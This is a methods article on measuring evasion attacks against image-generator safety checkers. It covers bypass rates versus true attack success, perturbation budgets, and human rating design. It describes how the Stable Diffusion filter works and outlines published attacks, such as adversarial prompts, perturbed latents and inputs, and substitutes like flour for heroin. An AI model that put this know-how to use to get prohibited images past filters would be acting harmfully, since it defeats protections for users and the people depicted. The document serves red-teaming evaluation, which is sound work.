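# Measuring whether adversarially perturbed images still depict prohibited content

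## Why getting past a safety checker is not yet a successful evasion

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, sometimes with a picture, into a new image. Companies that run them forbid some kinds of content, such as sexual images or gore, and many add a safety checker, a classifier that scores each generated image and releases or blocks it. Classifiers make mistakes, and an attacker can cause one by computing a small change to an image, called a perturbation, that shifts the classifier's output.

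Counting the images that get past a safety checker overstates how often attacks succeed, because the checker also passes images that contain nothing prohibited. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes evasion attacks on image classifiers as those in which the model assigns the altered image to the class the attacker wants, while humans still recognise the original class. The human condition usually holds without much checking when the attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a known object. It may not hold for generated images, which may never have contained the prohibited content or may have lost it during the attack, so someone has to look at them.

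### From prompt to picture, or to a black square

The generators in most of this research are latent diffusion models, which work mainly on a latent, a compact array of numbers that represents a picture. The model starts with random noise in that array, removes the noise over many steps guided by the prompt, and passes the result to a decoder, which turns it into pixels. *InGuard* (2026), a proposal for safety detection inside the generator, points out that latents differ from ordinary colour images in channel count, resolution and statistical distribution. People can't read latents, though a classifier can learn to, so any human check has to wait for the decoded picture.

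Next comes the safety checker. The one in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, came without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its steps from the code:

1. The generator produces an image from the prompt.
2. CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one vector space, converts the image into a vector.
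3. The checker computes how closely this vector points in the same direction as each of 17 stored vectors, which stand for sensitive concepts.
4. If any of the 17 similarities exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image. Otherwise the user gets the picture.

Three more stored vectors tighten the thresholds when an image lies close to them. The checker thus measures an image's closeness to a few fixed points, which is only a rough proxy for what the image shows. The 17 concepts that Rando and colleagues recovered all concerned sex or nudity, and violent images passed the checker. It also errs in the other direction, blocking 8 of 15 images for a prompt about Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit but none when the prompt named Joe Biden instead. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for a variant of the generator, says the checker "estimates whether generated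 images could be considered offensive or harmful". Even without an attack, its decision to block or release an image does not prove whether the content was prohibited.

Commercial systems now have more stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a policy check on the request before generation, and a multimodal safety model that checks all text and image inputs and then the finished picture before the user sees it. In the last step, as in 2022, a model assesses the picture and the user gets either the picture or nothing.

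### Where the perturbation goes

Researchers cap the size of a perturbation with a budget. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 8/255, which means that no colour value of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. But what a small budget guarantees depends on where the attacker applies the change.

The simplest case is a change to the finished image. *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025) defines this as adding a perturbation below a fixed maximum size to the generated image. Very small changes can be enough to fool a model. In a retrieval test in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), CLIP's performance at telling unsafe images from safe ones fell below 6% on perturbed images. This case is also the easiest to verify because the unperturbed image can serve as a reference. If people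 saw prohibited content in the reference and the change is tiny, the content is probably still there.

An attacker may instead alter the latent representation before the decoder turns it into pixels. *SC-Pro* (2025), a defence paper, draws on earlier studies that found small changes to the starting latent alter the generated image but preserve its meaning. It also notes that users of a real service cannot manipulate how the system samples its latents, so this case mainly concerns people who run the model themselves. A researcher can still obtain a reference image by running the generator from the unperturbed latent. The two images may show the same thing but differ throughout, for example in pose or background, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would overstate how much of the content was lost.

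Evasion is hardest to verify when the attack perturbs an input image. Many generators accept an image alongside the prompt, and Shi and colleagues perturb a harmless one so that the generator produces something entirely different. The perturbation budget limits how much the input changes, but not what the generator produces. If nobody can tell the perturbed input from the original, that is evidence that the attack is stealthy, but not evidence of what the output depicts. Running the generator on the clean input yields no prohibited image to compare with, so someone has to judge the output on its own.

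### Four outcomes, two of them merged

Once a generator has produced an image, two questions have yes-or-no answers: did the safety checker release it, and does it show prohibited content?

| | Prohibited | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Successful evasion | Harmless release |
| Blocked | Correct block | False alarm |

The bypass rate is the total of the top row divided by all attempts, while the attack success rate counts only the top-left cell over the same denominator. The bypass rate is therefore never lower than the attack success rate, and the difference between them is the share of attempts that produced harmless images the checker let through.

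That gap can be very large. OpenAI tested its ChatGPT Images 2.5 system on prompts written to elicit violating pictures. For the larger of its two models, 77.0% of prompts led to a safe picture, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. About 78% of attempts thus ended in a released image, some 72 times the share that ended in a harmful one. (These are adversarial prompts and not perturbations, the labels are automated, and the 21.9% does not separate correct blocks from false alarms.)

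The breakdown by category shows a bigger problem with relying on bypass rates. The system released an unsafe picture for 0.52% of sexual prompts and 0.35% of political ones, a difference that may well be due to chance. But it released a picture of any kind, safe or unsafe, for about 11% of sexual prompts and about 91% of political ones, so it looks eight times weaker on political content when judged by bypass rate.

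*Multimodal Prompt Decoupling Attack on the Safety Filters in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports a 100% pass rate for every attack method against Stable Diffusion 3.5, but that model has no safety filter, so the figure provides no information about the attacks. The methods did differ in how harmful their images were. One method, PGJ, had a relatively high bypass rate, but two automated judges rated a significant portion of its images harmless.

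### How a released image can be harmless

A prompt that someone has reworded until it passes the filter may no longer describe the prohibited content clearly enough for the generator to produce it. *TokenProber* (2025) reports that 34% of the adversarial prompts from SneakyPrompt, an earlier automated method, gave images without prohibited content. This failure cannot occur when the attacker perturbs a finished image that people have already confirmed as prohibited, which is another reason that case is easier to measure.

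A finished image can also fail because the perturbation has destroyed what it depicted. Enough noise turns any photograph into static, and a checker is right to release static. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests of commercial moderation services using ordinary edits such as blur and noise, which are cruder than computed perturbations. OpenAI's service originally flagged 912 of 1,000 pornographic images, but it labelled every one of those 912 "safe" at some strength of Gaussian noise. The paper warns that a changed verdict is uninformative once the image is "effectively destroyed", and its main comparison includes only versions that stayed close enough to the original on an image similarity metric. Salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white pixels over the picture, changed the verdict for 99.56% of the images at one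 strength or another, but for only 30.37% at the strongest setting that kept the similarity score at 0.6 or above (1 means identical). The paper gives no human ratings of what those images still showed.

An image can also come out sharp and intact but show something other than the target. In *Mirage*, when the attack used text targets, the generator Kandinsky 2.2 and Stable Diffusion's CLIP-based checker, every attempt ended in a released image, but only 51% counted as successes. To count, an output had to reach a minimum CLIP similarity to the target. Shi and colleagues explicitly state that released images that miss the target should not count as successful attacks.

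Their test, though, measures resemblance and doesn't assess harm. Some of the remaining 49% may show something prohibited that the attacker hadn't asked for, and some of the 51% may match the target's setting but lack the one element that made it prohibited. *JANUS* (2026), another attack paper, makes the same objection to CLIP scores, which it says reflect alignment with the request and cannot reliably indicate whether the content is unsafe, so it adds a separate measure of harmfulness.

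### Success as a product of conditions

A definition that covers all of these failures comes from Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a 2025 benchmark for attacks on image generators. It uses four functions. Take an original prohibited request $p_0$, the adversarial prompt $p$ that the attacker makes from it, and the resulting image $x$:

- $C_p(p) = 1$ if the prompt checker lets the prompt through, and 0 if it blocks it.
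- $C_i(x) = 1$ if the image checker (the safety checker, in the terms used so far) releases the image.
- $J(x) = 1$ if a judge, meaning a person or a model other than the safety checker, finds the image harmful.
- $A(p_0, x) = 1$ if the image matches the original request.

An attempt succeeds only if all four equal 1, so one can write success as a product:

$$\text{success} = C_p(p) \cdot C_i(x) \cdot J(x) \cdot A(p_0, x)$$

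A 1 means "safe" when it comes from a checker and "harmful" when it comes from the judge. By definition, the checker and the judge disagree about any successful evasion. Jin and colleagues define alignment as a degree between 0 and 1 but then require it to equal 1. Hardly any image would reach that on a continuous scale, so in practice anyone applying the definition has to choose a cut-off.

Their definition concerns adversarial prompts, but it also applies to perturbations if $x$ is the perturbed image and both the checker and the judge score that image. Alecci and colleagues instead take the moderation service's verdict on the clean image as the evidence that the image was unsafe, and record a success when the verdict on the altered image changes. They do this deliberately, to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. But if the verdict on the clean image was a false alarm, an edit that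 corrects the error is still counted as a successful attack.

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker makes 200 attempts. The prompt checker stops 20 of them, and the image checker blocks 60 of the 180 images that follow. Of the 120 released images, the judge finds 50 harmful. The other 70 are harmless. In 35 of them the prohibited content never appeared, in 20 the perturbation destroyed it, and in 15 the subject drifted to something innocent. Of the 50 harmful images, 10 show a different kind of prohibited content from what the attacker requested.

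| Conditions met | Attempts | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| $C_p$ | 180 | 90% |
| $C_p \cdot C_i$ | 120 | 60% (bypass rate) |
| $C_p \cdot C_i \cdot J$ | 50 | 25% (attack success rate) |
| $C_p \cdot C_i \cdot J \cdot A$ | 40 | 20% (full definition) |

An image of pure static that passes both checkers scores $1 \cdot 1 \cdot 0 \cdot 0 = 0$. It counts toward the 60% but not toward any of the figures below it.

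*JailbreakDiffBench* reports a success rate that corresponds to the 25%, not the 20%. The formula in its supplementary material multiplies the results of the two checkers and the judge, and leaves alignment as a separate score. Including alignment and leaving it out are both defensible. An operator cares whether a user saw gore, whatever the user typed, while a researcher studying how much control an attacker has will want the image to match the prompt. The supplement also defines a human-verified success rate, which multiplies the same product by a yes-or-no verdict from human annotators. The annotators can therefore remove an image from the count but cannot add one that the automated judge missed.

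Other papers use the same names for different quantities. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the bypass rate covers only the prompt filter, and the attack success rate has two versions. One generates a single image per prompt, while the other generates four and counts a success if a detector flags at least one. If each image had an independent 20% chance of success, the four-image rate would be $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, for the same attack on the same system. Shi and colleagues allow up to 20 queries per target before recording a failure to bypass.

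## What counts as still depicting prohibited content

A verdict that a released image still depicts prohibited content can mean three different things:

- The perturbed image shows the same scene as its reference image.
- It shows some prohibited content, of whatever kind.
- It shows the content that the attacker asked for.

Each of the three can hold without the other two, but all three usually hold when someone makes a tiny change to a finished image that people have already judged prohibited. Papers therefore often report a test of one as if it covered the others.

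In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) show that an image can lose its prohibited content while the scene stays the same. They built 1,510 pairs of images by having a model edit an unsafe picture until it no longer broke a given policy, changing as little else as possible. They argue that most unsafe images contain only one thing that makes them unsafe, such as blood or a weapon, so a small edit is enough. The edits had no perturbation budget, so they don't show that adversarial perturbations often remove prohibited content while preserving the scene.

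An image can also be prohibited without matching the reference or the request, as when an attacker asks for gore and the perturbed latent decodes to a nude. Conversely, the image an attacker requests may contain nothing prohibited. For example, Stable Diffusion's checker often blocked a picture of Donald Trump in a swimsuit. An attacker who perturbs the starting latent until such a picture gets through has the requested image, perhaps in a different pose from the blocked one, but most policies would allow it.

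What a perturbed image must still depict depends on what the attacker wants. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by the constraints they work under. A troll who wants to get anything objectionable onto a social network needs only some prohibited content. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a particular person needs the picture to clearly show that person. Neither needs the image to look untouched. Viewers of a pirated boxing match tolerate odd cropping, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can detect. An image can therefore look different from its reference and still be a successful evasion.

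If evaluators want to test the first claim, they should specify what has to stay the same. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of exercises altered to hinder cheating with AI, did this in two ways. Three annotators compared 300 pairs of clean and altered images, without knowing which was which, and judged whether both had the same answerable content, with "unsure" as an option. Separately, each assessor saw only one version of a question and estimated how likely students were to give a particular answer. The estimates for the two versions differed by 0.0275 on average, within a margin of 0.05 that the researchers had fixed in advance. To apply the first method to prohibited images, evaluators would ask annotators whether the thing that made the reference prohibited appears in both images. For the second, they would show the reference to some people and the perturbed image to others,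 then compare how often each group calls its image prohibited.

### From a written policy to a label

The second claim needs a written policy. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for image safety classifiers, uses OpenAI's content policy for the image generator DALL·E. The policy has 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, political content, public and personal health, and spam.

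Most people would not consider some of these harmful. The political category includes politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and the health category includes disease prevention, such as vaccination. A company may have its own reasons for keeping such pictures out of its product. A judge who applies this policy has to flag them, and one who relies on a personal sense of harm instead will produce a different success rate from the same images.

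Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 images, some from the web and some AI-generated, by searching for keywords based on the definitions. Three of the authors, who agreed with each other only moderately, used the definitions to mark each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable. They then assigned each unsafe image to one category, choosing the predominant one if the image broke several rules. Using a single category can cause errors when testing the third claim. If an attacker asks for nudity and gets a nude covered in blood, the annotators might label it as shocking content, and a comparison of categories would then wrongly show that the attacker didn't get the requested content. Letting annotators choose several categories avoids this.

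The "not applicable" label is mainly for images that nobody can classify, for example because they are blurry or contain unidentifiable text. It was given to 2,786 images, or 22% of the collection. Before any perturbation, the share was 13% for images from the web and 29% for AI-generated ones. An evaluator who finds many unclassifiable images after an attack should therefore label the reference images too, because they may otherwise mistake flaws from the image generator for effects of the perturbation.

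Qu and colleagues left unclassifiable images out of their benchmark, which makes sense for testing classifiers because these images have no correct label. Leaving them out of an attack success rate would be a mistake. Excluding them raised the unsafe share of the collection from 31% to 40%. Similarly, if an attack makes a fifth of its images unrecognizable, dropping those images raises its reported success rate. An image that nobody can make out doesn't show prohibited content, so it should stay in the denominator and count as a failure.

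### Paintings

A policy that prohibits nudity may not specify whether a painted nude counts. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe when it is represented artistically. They chose to label images by their content and intention, regardless of form.

Whether a policy exempts art affects whether a classifier's verdict counts as a mistake. In one study, many of the AI-generated sexual images that three classifiers had been marked wrong for passing as safe showed nudity in an artistic style. Under a policy that exempts art, some of those verdicts would have been correct. An attack that drifts towards painterly images would therefore score well with a judge who counts artistic nudity as prohibited and badly with one who exempts it, even though both agree on what the images show.

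Their follow-up experiment also shows how easily a change of style can alter content, even when researchers want the content to survive and use a tool meant to preserve shapes. They took 40 realistic unsafe photographs and used Stable Diffusion to make six oil-painting versions of each, at increasing strengths. They also arranged each photograph in grids of three sizes, which brought the total to nine variations per photograph. After checking by hand for versions whose content had changed, they kept 17 of the 40 originals, with 153 variations. That is all nine variations for each of the 17, so they apparently dropped an original if any of its versions failed the check. The 23 dropped originals therefore don't show how many individual paintings had changed, but for most photographs at least one probably had.

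### Flour that looks like heroin

Even sharp images can be ambiguous. *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "perceptual confusion" for cases in which people can't tell what an image depicts. Its examples include flour that may look like heroin and a cup of red liquid that could be blood, watermelon juice or paint. Such cases raise the question of whether the label should follow what the image was made from or what viewers see.

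The argument for labeling generated images by what viewers see is that no actual flour or heroin was photographed. If a prompt for flour and a prompt for heroin produced the same file, a label based on the prompt would make that file acceptable in one case and prohibited in the other, and no checker that looks only at the image could get both right. Other people who see the image usually don't see the prompt either.

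What viewers see in an image depends heavily on what they are told about it. A bag of white powder probably looks like heroin next to a caption about drug dealing and like flour next to a recipe. A rule against everything that someone might take for heroin would also prohibit many pictures of baking. For some rules, the image's origin is what matters. For example, a fake nude made from a real person's photograph wrongs that person even if strangers don't recognise them.

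What viewers see seems the better default for counting evasions of an image checker, because the checker has to decide from the same picture. The evaluator then has to find out what viewers see, ideally by asking them what the powder is before mentioning drugs. If 40% say heroin and the rest say flour or sugar, the evaluator needs a rule, fixed in advance, for whether the image still counts as depicting heroin.

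Huang and colleagues, who developed the PGJ method discussed earlier, didn't measure whether their images still depict prohibited content. Their "attack success rate" counts every prompt that gets past the safety filter, so it is a bypass rate in the terms used here. They also report how well an automatic caption of each image matches the original unsafe prompt, but a model's caption for an image of white powder, for example, is not evidence of what people would take the powder to be.

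### Political images need a recognisable person

The conditions for success also vary by category. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *PC²*, studied fabricated images of real politicians, and defined the attack success rate over $N$ prompts as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, Gen(y_i) \wedge Sem(y_i, x_i) \wedge ID(y_i, x_i) \,\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt and $y_i$ the system's output. The bracket contributes 1 if the system generated an image instead of refusing ($Gen$), the image preserves the politically sensitive meaning of the request ($Sem$), and it shows the intended public figure recognisably ($ID$). Human annotators judged $Sem$ and $ID$.

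They include the identity condition because a sexually explicit image is harmful even when the person in it is anonymous or fictitious, whereas a political fake loses most of its effect if nobody knows who it shows. A perturbation that smudges the face therefore leaves a nude just as prohibited, but it can make the person in a political fake unrecognizable. For political fakes, the second and third claims are nearly the same, because the person the attacker asked for is part of what makes the image prohibited.

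The meaning condition exists because the harm comes from a combination of elements. Choi and colleagues consider a politician waving a national flag generally neutral, but the same politician waving an Al-Qaeda flag inflammatory. The policy behind *UnsafeBench* is much broader, since its political category includes politicians regardless of context. A picture of a president with a national flag could therefore correctly receive opposite labels under the two definitions.

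Look-alikes do badly when a prompt pairs a public figure with a sensitive object or gesture. On 121 such prompts, PGJ scored 4.96% (6 successes) against the image generator in GPT-4o. Choi and colleagues explain that a banner with Islamic lettering, which PGJ used in place of an Al-Qaeda flag, no longer carries the political meaning. White powder may pass for heroin because a viewer has little else to go on, but a flag has to match the group's actual design. Another older method, which made the politicians anonymous, scored 0%. These scores don't separate lost meaning from refusals, so some of the failures may be blocked requests.

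### When a small change alters the true label

So far, the perturbation itself has mostly been innocent: the trouble came from vague policies and ambiguous pictures. But a small change can also alter what an image truly shows. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) rules this out by definition. If $h$ is the classifier and $h^\star$ gives the true label, a perturbation $\delta$ of an image $x$ is adversarial only if

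$$h^\star(x+\delta) = h^\star(x) \quad \text{and} \quad h(x+\delta) \neq h^\star(x+\delta)$$

Under this definition, a perturbation is adversarial if the image's true label stays the same and the classifier gets it wrong. A perturbation of zero therefore counts as adversarial if the classifier already mislabels the clean image. When testing a safety checker, evaluators should first run the reference images through it and set aside any prohibited ones that it releases without an attack.

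Much research on perturbations doesn't check the first condition and assumes that a change within the budget can't affect the true label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested that assumption on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They searched for small changes that would make people read a different digit, then showed the results to 40 people. Each person labelled 100 images, half of them untouched. Everyone got 98 out of 100 untouched digits right, and over 90% of people got the other two right. An altered digit counted as changed if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on the same new digit.

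| Change made to 100 digits | New digit | Original digit | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (26 on average) | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range | 14 | 74 | 12 |

The paper's summary gives higher figures, 55% and 21%, which probably count every digit for which the new reading was the most common answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by much the same team, gives 55 as the number at 70% agreement. But it leaves the other two figures at 34 and 18, so the three add up to 107 instead of 100, and 48 is the safer figure.

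The follow-up also tried a budget of 0.4, which changed the label for 37% of digits when they were altered automatically and 88% when one of the authors altered them by hand. It then ran a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness on the 100 automatically altered digits. The classifier was right 96% of the time when scored against the original labels, but the same predictions were right only 63% of the time when scored against what people saw in the altered images.

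These rates don't carry over to explicit images. The researchers were trying to change what people saw, while someone attacking a safety checker wants people to still see the explicit content. A few strokes separate a 3 from a 5, but a perturbation would have to obscure many more cues to hide a nude that fills the frame. The limit of 0.3 of the brightness range is also nearly ten times the 8/255 that is common for colour images.

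*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) comes closer on two of these points. It used a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and an ordinary attack that aimed only to fool the classifier. The attack succeeded on 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled those images, and could not reliably identify the correct class for 727 of them. Of the 727, 39% clearly showed an object of the wrong class, and the rest showed nothing clear. Removing the 727 from the test set lowers the attack's success rate from 26.3% to 20.5%. The judges were few and mostly members of the team, and people also mislabelled some of the clean versions, so the attack can't be responsible for all 727 failures. The classifier was also unusually robust. Attacks on weaker classifiers may need less visible changes, which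 suggests that checking the images will matter more as safety checkers get harder to fool.

None of these experiments used explicit images, so conclusions about such images rest partly on reasoning. The risk is probably low where the prohibited content is large and obvious, and higher where it is a small symbol, a gesture or a line of text. The risk also depends on the type of budget. If each colour value can change by at most 8, a black symbol on a white wall still differs from the wall by at least 239 out of 255 and stays visible, though a faint symbol that differs by 16 or less could vanish. A budget on the total size of the change doesn't protect the symbol in this way, because the attacker can concentrate the whole change on it. Jacobsen and colleagues turned a tennis ball in a photograph into a strawberry with a total change of 23.2, while a slightly larger change of 24.3 was imperceptible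 because it was spread across the whole picture. Erasing the symbol is also an effective way to lower a checker's score, so an automated search may well do it.

Tramèr and colleagues prove a related limit on measuring distance instead of inspecting the images. If a distance measure always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, one could correctly label any new image by its nearest neighbour, so building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

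The true label can also change in the attacker's favour. An attacker might start with an acceptable image that the checker correctly releases, then alter it slightly so that people see prohibited content but the checker still releases it. Under the 2025 definition, that change would not be adversarial, because the true label has changed. A success count that requires the true label to stay the same would exclude the image, even though a user has seen prohibited content.

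## How human ratings are collected and how far they can be trusted

Even studies that rely on automated judges need people to check the verdicts. People also make mistakes, because they guess from context, get tired and apply their own standards. Rating studies are designed to guard against these errors, but if researchers report only that people checked the images, readers cannot tell which precautions were taken.

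### Choosing the images and wording the question

Suppose an attack yields 2,000 released images and the researchers can pay for ratings of 300. They should draw the 300 at random, because people who pick by hand tend to choose striking examples, which makes the estimated success rate too high. Drawing equal numbers from each category also distorts the estimate unless the researchers weight each category by its share of the released images. Suppose 90% of the released images came from requests for nudity and 80% of those show nudity, while 10% came from requests for gore and 20% of those show gore. The true share of prohibited images is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 74%, but an equally split sample without weighting would give an estimate of 50%. The researchers still have to multiply the share of released images that are prohibited by the bypass rate to get the attack success rate.

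Raters need written criteria, or each will apply a personal idea of what is prohibited. The wording matters especially for perturbed images. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 comments from people who had rated AI-generated images for harm. The commenters often cited distortion, poor image quality and mismatches between prompt and picture as part of the harm. An attack that warps a face could therefore raise harm ratings without adding any prohibited content. Asking raters whether a picture shows a naked person is safer than asking how harmful it is.

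Raters can still interpret the same criteria differently, and a pilot round reveals this before it affects the results. In their study of fake political images, Choi and colleagues ran a pilot with 40 images that they kept out of the main evaluation. Five annotators labelled the first 20 without guidelines, discussed their disagreements and used the discussion to write criteria for political meaning and identity. They then labelled the other 20 using these criteria and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

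For the main evaluation, though, Choi and colleagues divided the images among the five annotators, so each image got only one label. The 0.84 comes from 20 pilot images. If one annotator became more lenient later, the researchers had no way to detect it.

### Keeping raters from guessing the answer

Raters should not know which attack produced an image, whether anyone perturbed it, or what the safety checker decided. Researchers who rate images from both their own attack and a rival's may unintentionally favour their own. A rater who knows that every image comes from a successful bypass may expect prohibited content and so see it in an image that is too blurred to tell.

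The prompt can also influence raters. Wang and colleagues discuss an image that came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Raters chose "violent" as a reason for harm 28 times and "not harmful" 4 times, and some commented that people who hadn't read the description would take the paint for blood. The prompt made this picture seem more innocent, but it probably has the opposite effect with perturbed images, since a rater who has just read a request for a nude may see one in a picture that is too noisy to make out. Raters should therefore label the picture before seeing the prompt, and read the prompt afterwards only if the study also measures whether the picture matches the request.

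Blinding works only if the set contains more than one kind of image. If all 300 are released attack images, a rater who clicks "prohibited" every time produces a 100% success rate that can't be distinguished from a real one. Adding harmless images shows how often raters flag acceptable content, and adding unperturbed reference images of prohibited content shows how often they miss it. The references also help separate the effect of the perturbation from the raters' own errors. If raters flag 80% of the perturbed images but only 90% of the references, the perturbation accounts for about 10 of the 20 missing percentage points. Each rater should see only one version of an image, because a rater who remembers the clean version will recognise its content in the perturbed one.

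Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) used items with known answers to check raters in *Adversarial Nibbler*, a competition in which members of the public looked for innocent-seeming prompts that produced unsafe images. Fourteen professional raters checked the 1,518 submissions, and 10% of each rater's items had known answers. On those items, the raters got 92% of the image labels right on average, and none fell below the 85% cut-off. Researchers tend to choose clear cases as known-answer items, so accuracy on ambiguous images is probably lower.

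### From several labels to one verdict

Several people should label each image without seeing one another's answers, because a confident first answer tends to pull the later ones along. A majority vote then removes much of the individual carelessness. If each rater errs on 10% of images, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

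or 2.8%, and a majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. The benefit is smaller when raters make the same mistakes for the same reason, for example because the written criteria are vague about one kind of picture.

Researchers can combine raters' labels by majority vote or by averaging. With averaging, an image counts as 0.4 if two of five raters flag it. If two of five raters flag each of 100 images, the success rate is 0% by majority vote and 40% by averaging. A majority vote makes sense when each image has a correct label under the policy and raters sometimes miss it. Averaging is better for estimating what share of viewers would see prohibited content in an image.

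How much the rule matters depends on the category. Five raters checked each image in *Adversarial Nibbler*, and Quaye and colleagues give the number of images that at least one, two or three of them assigned to each type of harm:

| Type of harm | Submitted by participants | At least 1 rater | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
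| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |

The count barely depends on the threshold for sexual images, but for stereotypes it falls from 150 to 3. A researcher could therefore report very different success rates for stereotypes by choosing the threshold after seeing the labels, so the study plan should specify it.

### Six evaluators in MMA-Diffusion

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023) give an early example of human ratings for image perturbations in *MMA-Diffusion*. They asked Stable Diffusion to edit pictures of people into nudes, and perturbed each input picture so that the safety checker would let the result through. For ethical reasons, they used synthetic people from the gallery of Midjourney, another image generator. They first confirmed that the checker blocked the edited picture without the perturbation, which rules out pictures that would have got through anyway.

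Yang and colleagues report using 60 perturbed inputs and average the results of six evaluators who worked independently. An attempt counted as a success only if the checker released the image and the evaluators judged it explicit. The success rate was 78.69% with one image per input and 88.52% with four, where one success was enough. The same perturbations did much worse against two checkers they had not been computed for. With four images per input, the rates were 30.91% against MHSC and 20% against Q16.

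If each image had an independent 78.69% chance of success, at least one of four images would succeed $1 - 0.2131^4$, or 99.8%, of the time. The actual figure was 88.52%, so failures clustered, with some inputs failing all four times. In such a study, rating images from new inputs would therefore add more information than rating more images from the same inputs.

No number of successes out of 60 gives 88.52%, even after averaging six people's counts, but 54 out of 61 does, and 48 out of 61 gives 78.69%. Six people's counts usually wouldn't average to a whole number, so perhaps the evaluators agreed about every input, or the team merged their verdicts before counting. Yang and colleagues don't explain these figures or give any measure of agreement.

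*MMA-Diffusion* doesn't give written criteria for its human ratings. Its supplement shows failed attempts in which the picture didn't adequately convey nudity, and adds only that these reflect the evaluators' "average criteria", which suggests that the evaluators used their own standards. The paper also doesn't mention who the evaluators were, whether they knew that the pictures came from an attack, or whether the set included harmless pictures. Nudity is a fairly clear category, so the resulting error may be small, but readers can't check this.

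The paper also gives no separate bypass rate for the image attack, so readers can't tell how many failures the checker blocked and how many the evaluators rejected. The evaluators' verdicts can matter a great deal. In the paper's test of text prompts on Midjourney, 19 of 30 adversarial prompts meant to produce racist images got past the filter, but the evaluators accepted the results of only 3 because they found nothing discriminatory in the others.

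### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as a kappa, because raters can agree on a high percentage of images by luck. For two raters, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the two agree. The term $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random, while still using each label as often as before. Two invented sets of 100 images show how it behaves:

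| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say unsafe | 40 | 85 |
| Both raters say safe | 40 | 5 |
| Only rater A says unsafe | 10 | 5 |
| Only rater B says unsafe | 10 | 5 |
| Agreement ($p_o$) | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement ($p_e$) | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In the balanced set, each rater calls 50 images unsafe, so chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$ and kappa is $(0.80 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.60$. In the lopsided set, each rater calls 90 images unsafe. Chance agreement is then $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44$.

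Kappa is lower in the lopsided set even though the raters agree more often, because two people who each say "unsafe" 90% of the time would agree about most images by chance. Kappa then depends mostly on whether they pick out the same safe images, and they agreed on only 5 of the 15 images that at least one of them called safe.

This matters for attack studies because a successful attack produces a lopsided set, where a low kappa doesn't necessarily make the success rate uncertain. In the lopsided set, 85 images count as unsafe if both raters have to agree and 95 if either is enough. In the balanced set, the counts are 40 and 60, a wider range even though kappa is higher.

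Adding easy images also raises kappa. If researchers add 80 harmless images to the lopsided set and both raters pass all of them, chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.89, even though the raters still disagree about the same 10 attack images. Researchers who mix in harmless images should calculate agreement separately for the attack images and publish the counts so that readers can do the same calculation.

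Qu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 for *UnsafeBench*. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance and can be used with more than two raters. Two authors independently labelled each image, and a third labelled those they disagreed on. The majority label was then used. This gives the same final labels as having all three label every image, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree, and it takes less work. Qu and colleagues don't explain what they did when all three chose different labels.

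If the annotators used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final data (47% safe, 31% unsafe and 22% not applicable), chance agreement would be about 37%, and a kappa of 0.47 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 66% of the images. Researchers working from the same written definitions may therefore have disagreed on about a third of the images. Some of these disagreements were probably about whether an image could be classified. The policy also had 11 categories, several of them vague, so raters who only have to recognise nudity should agree more often.

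### Different people, different labels

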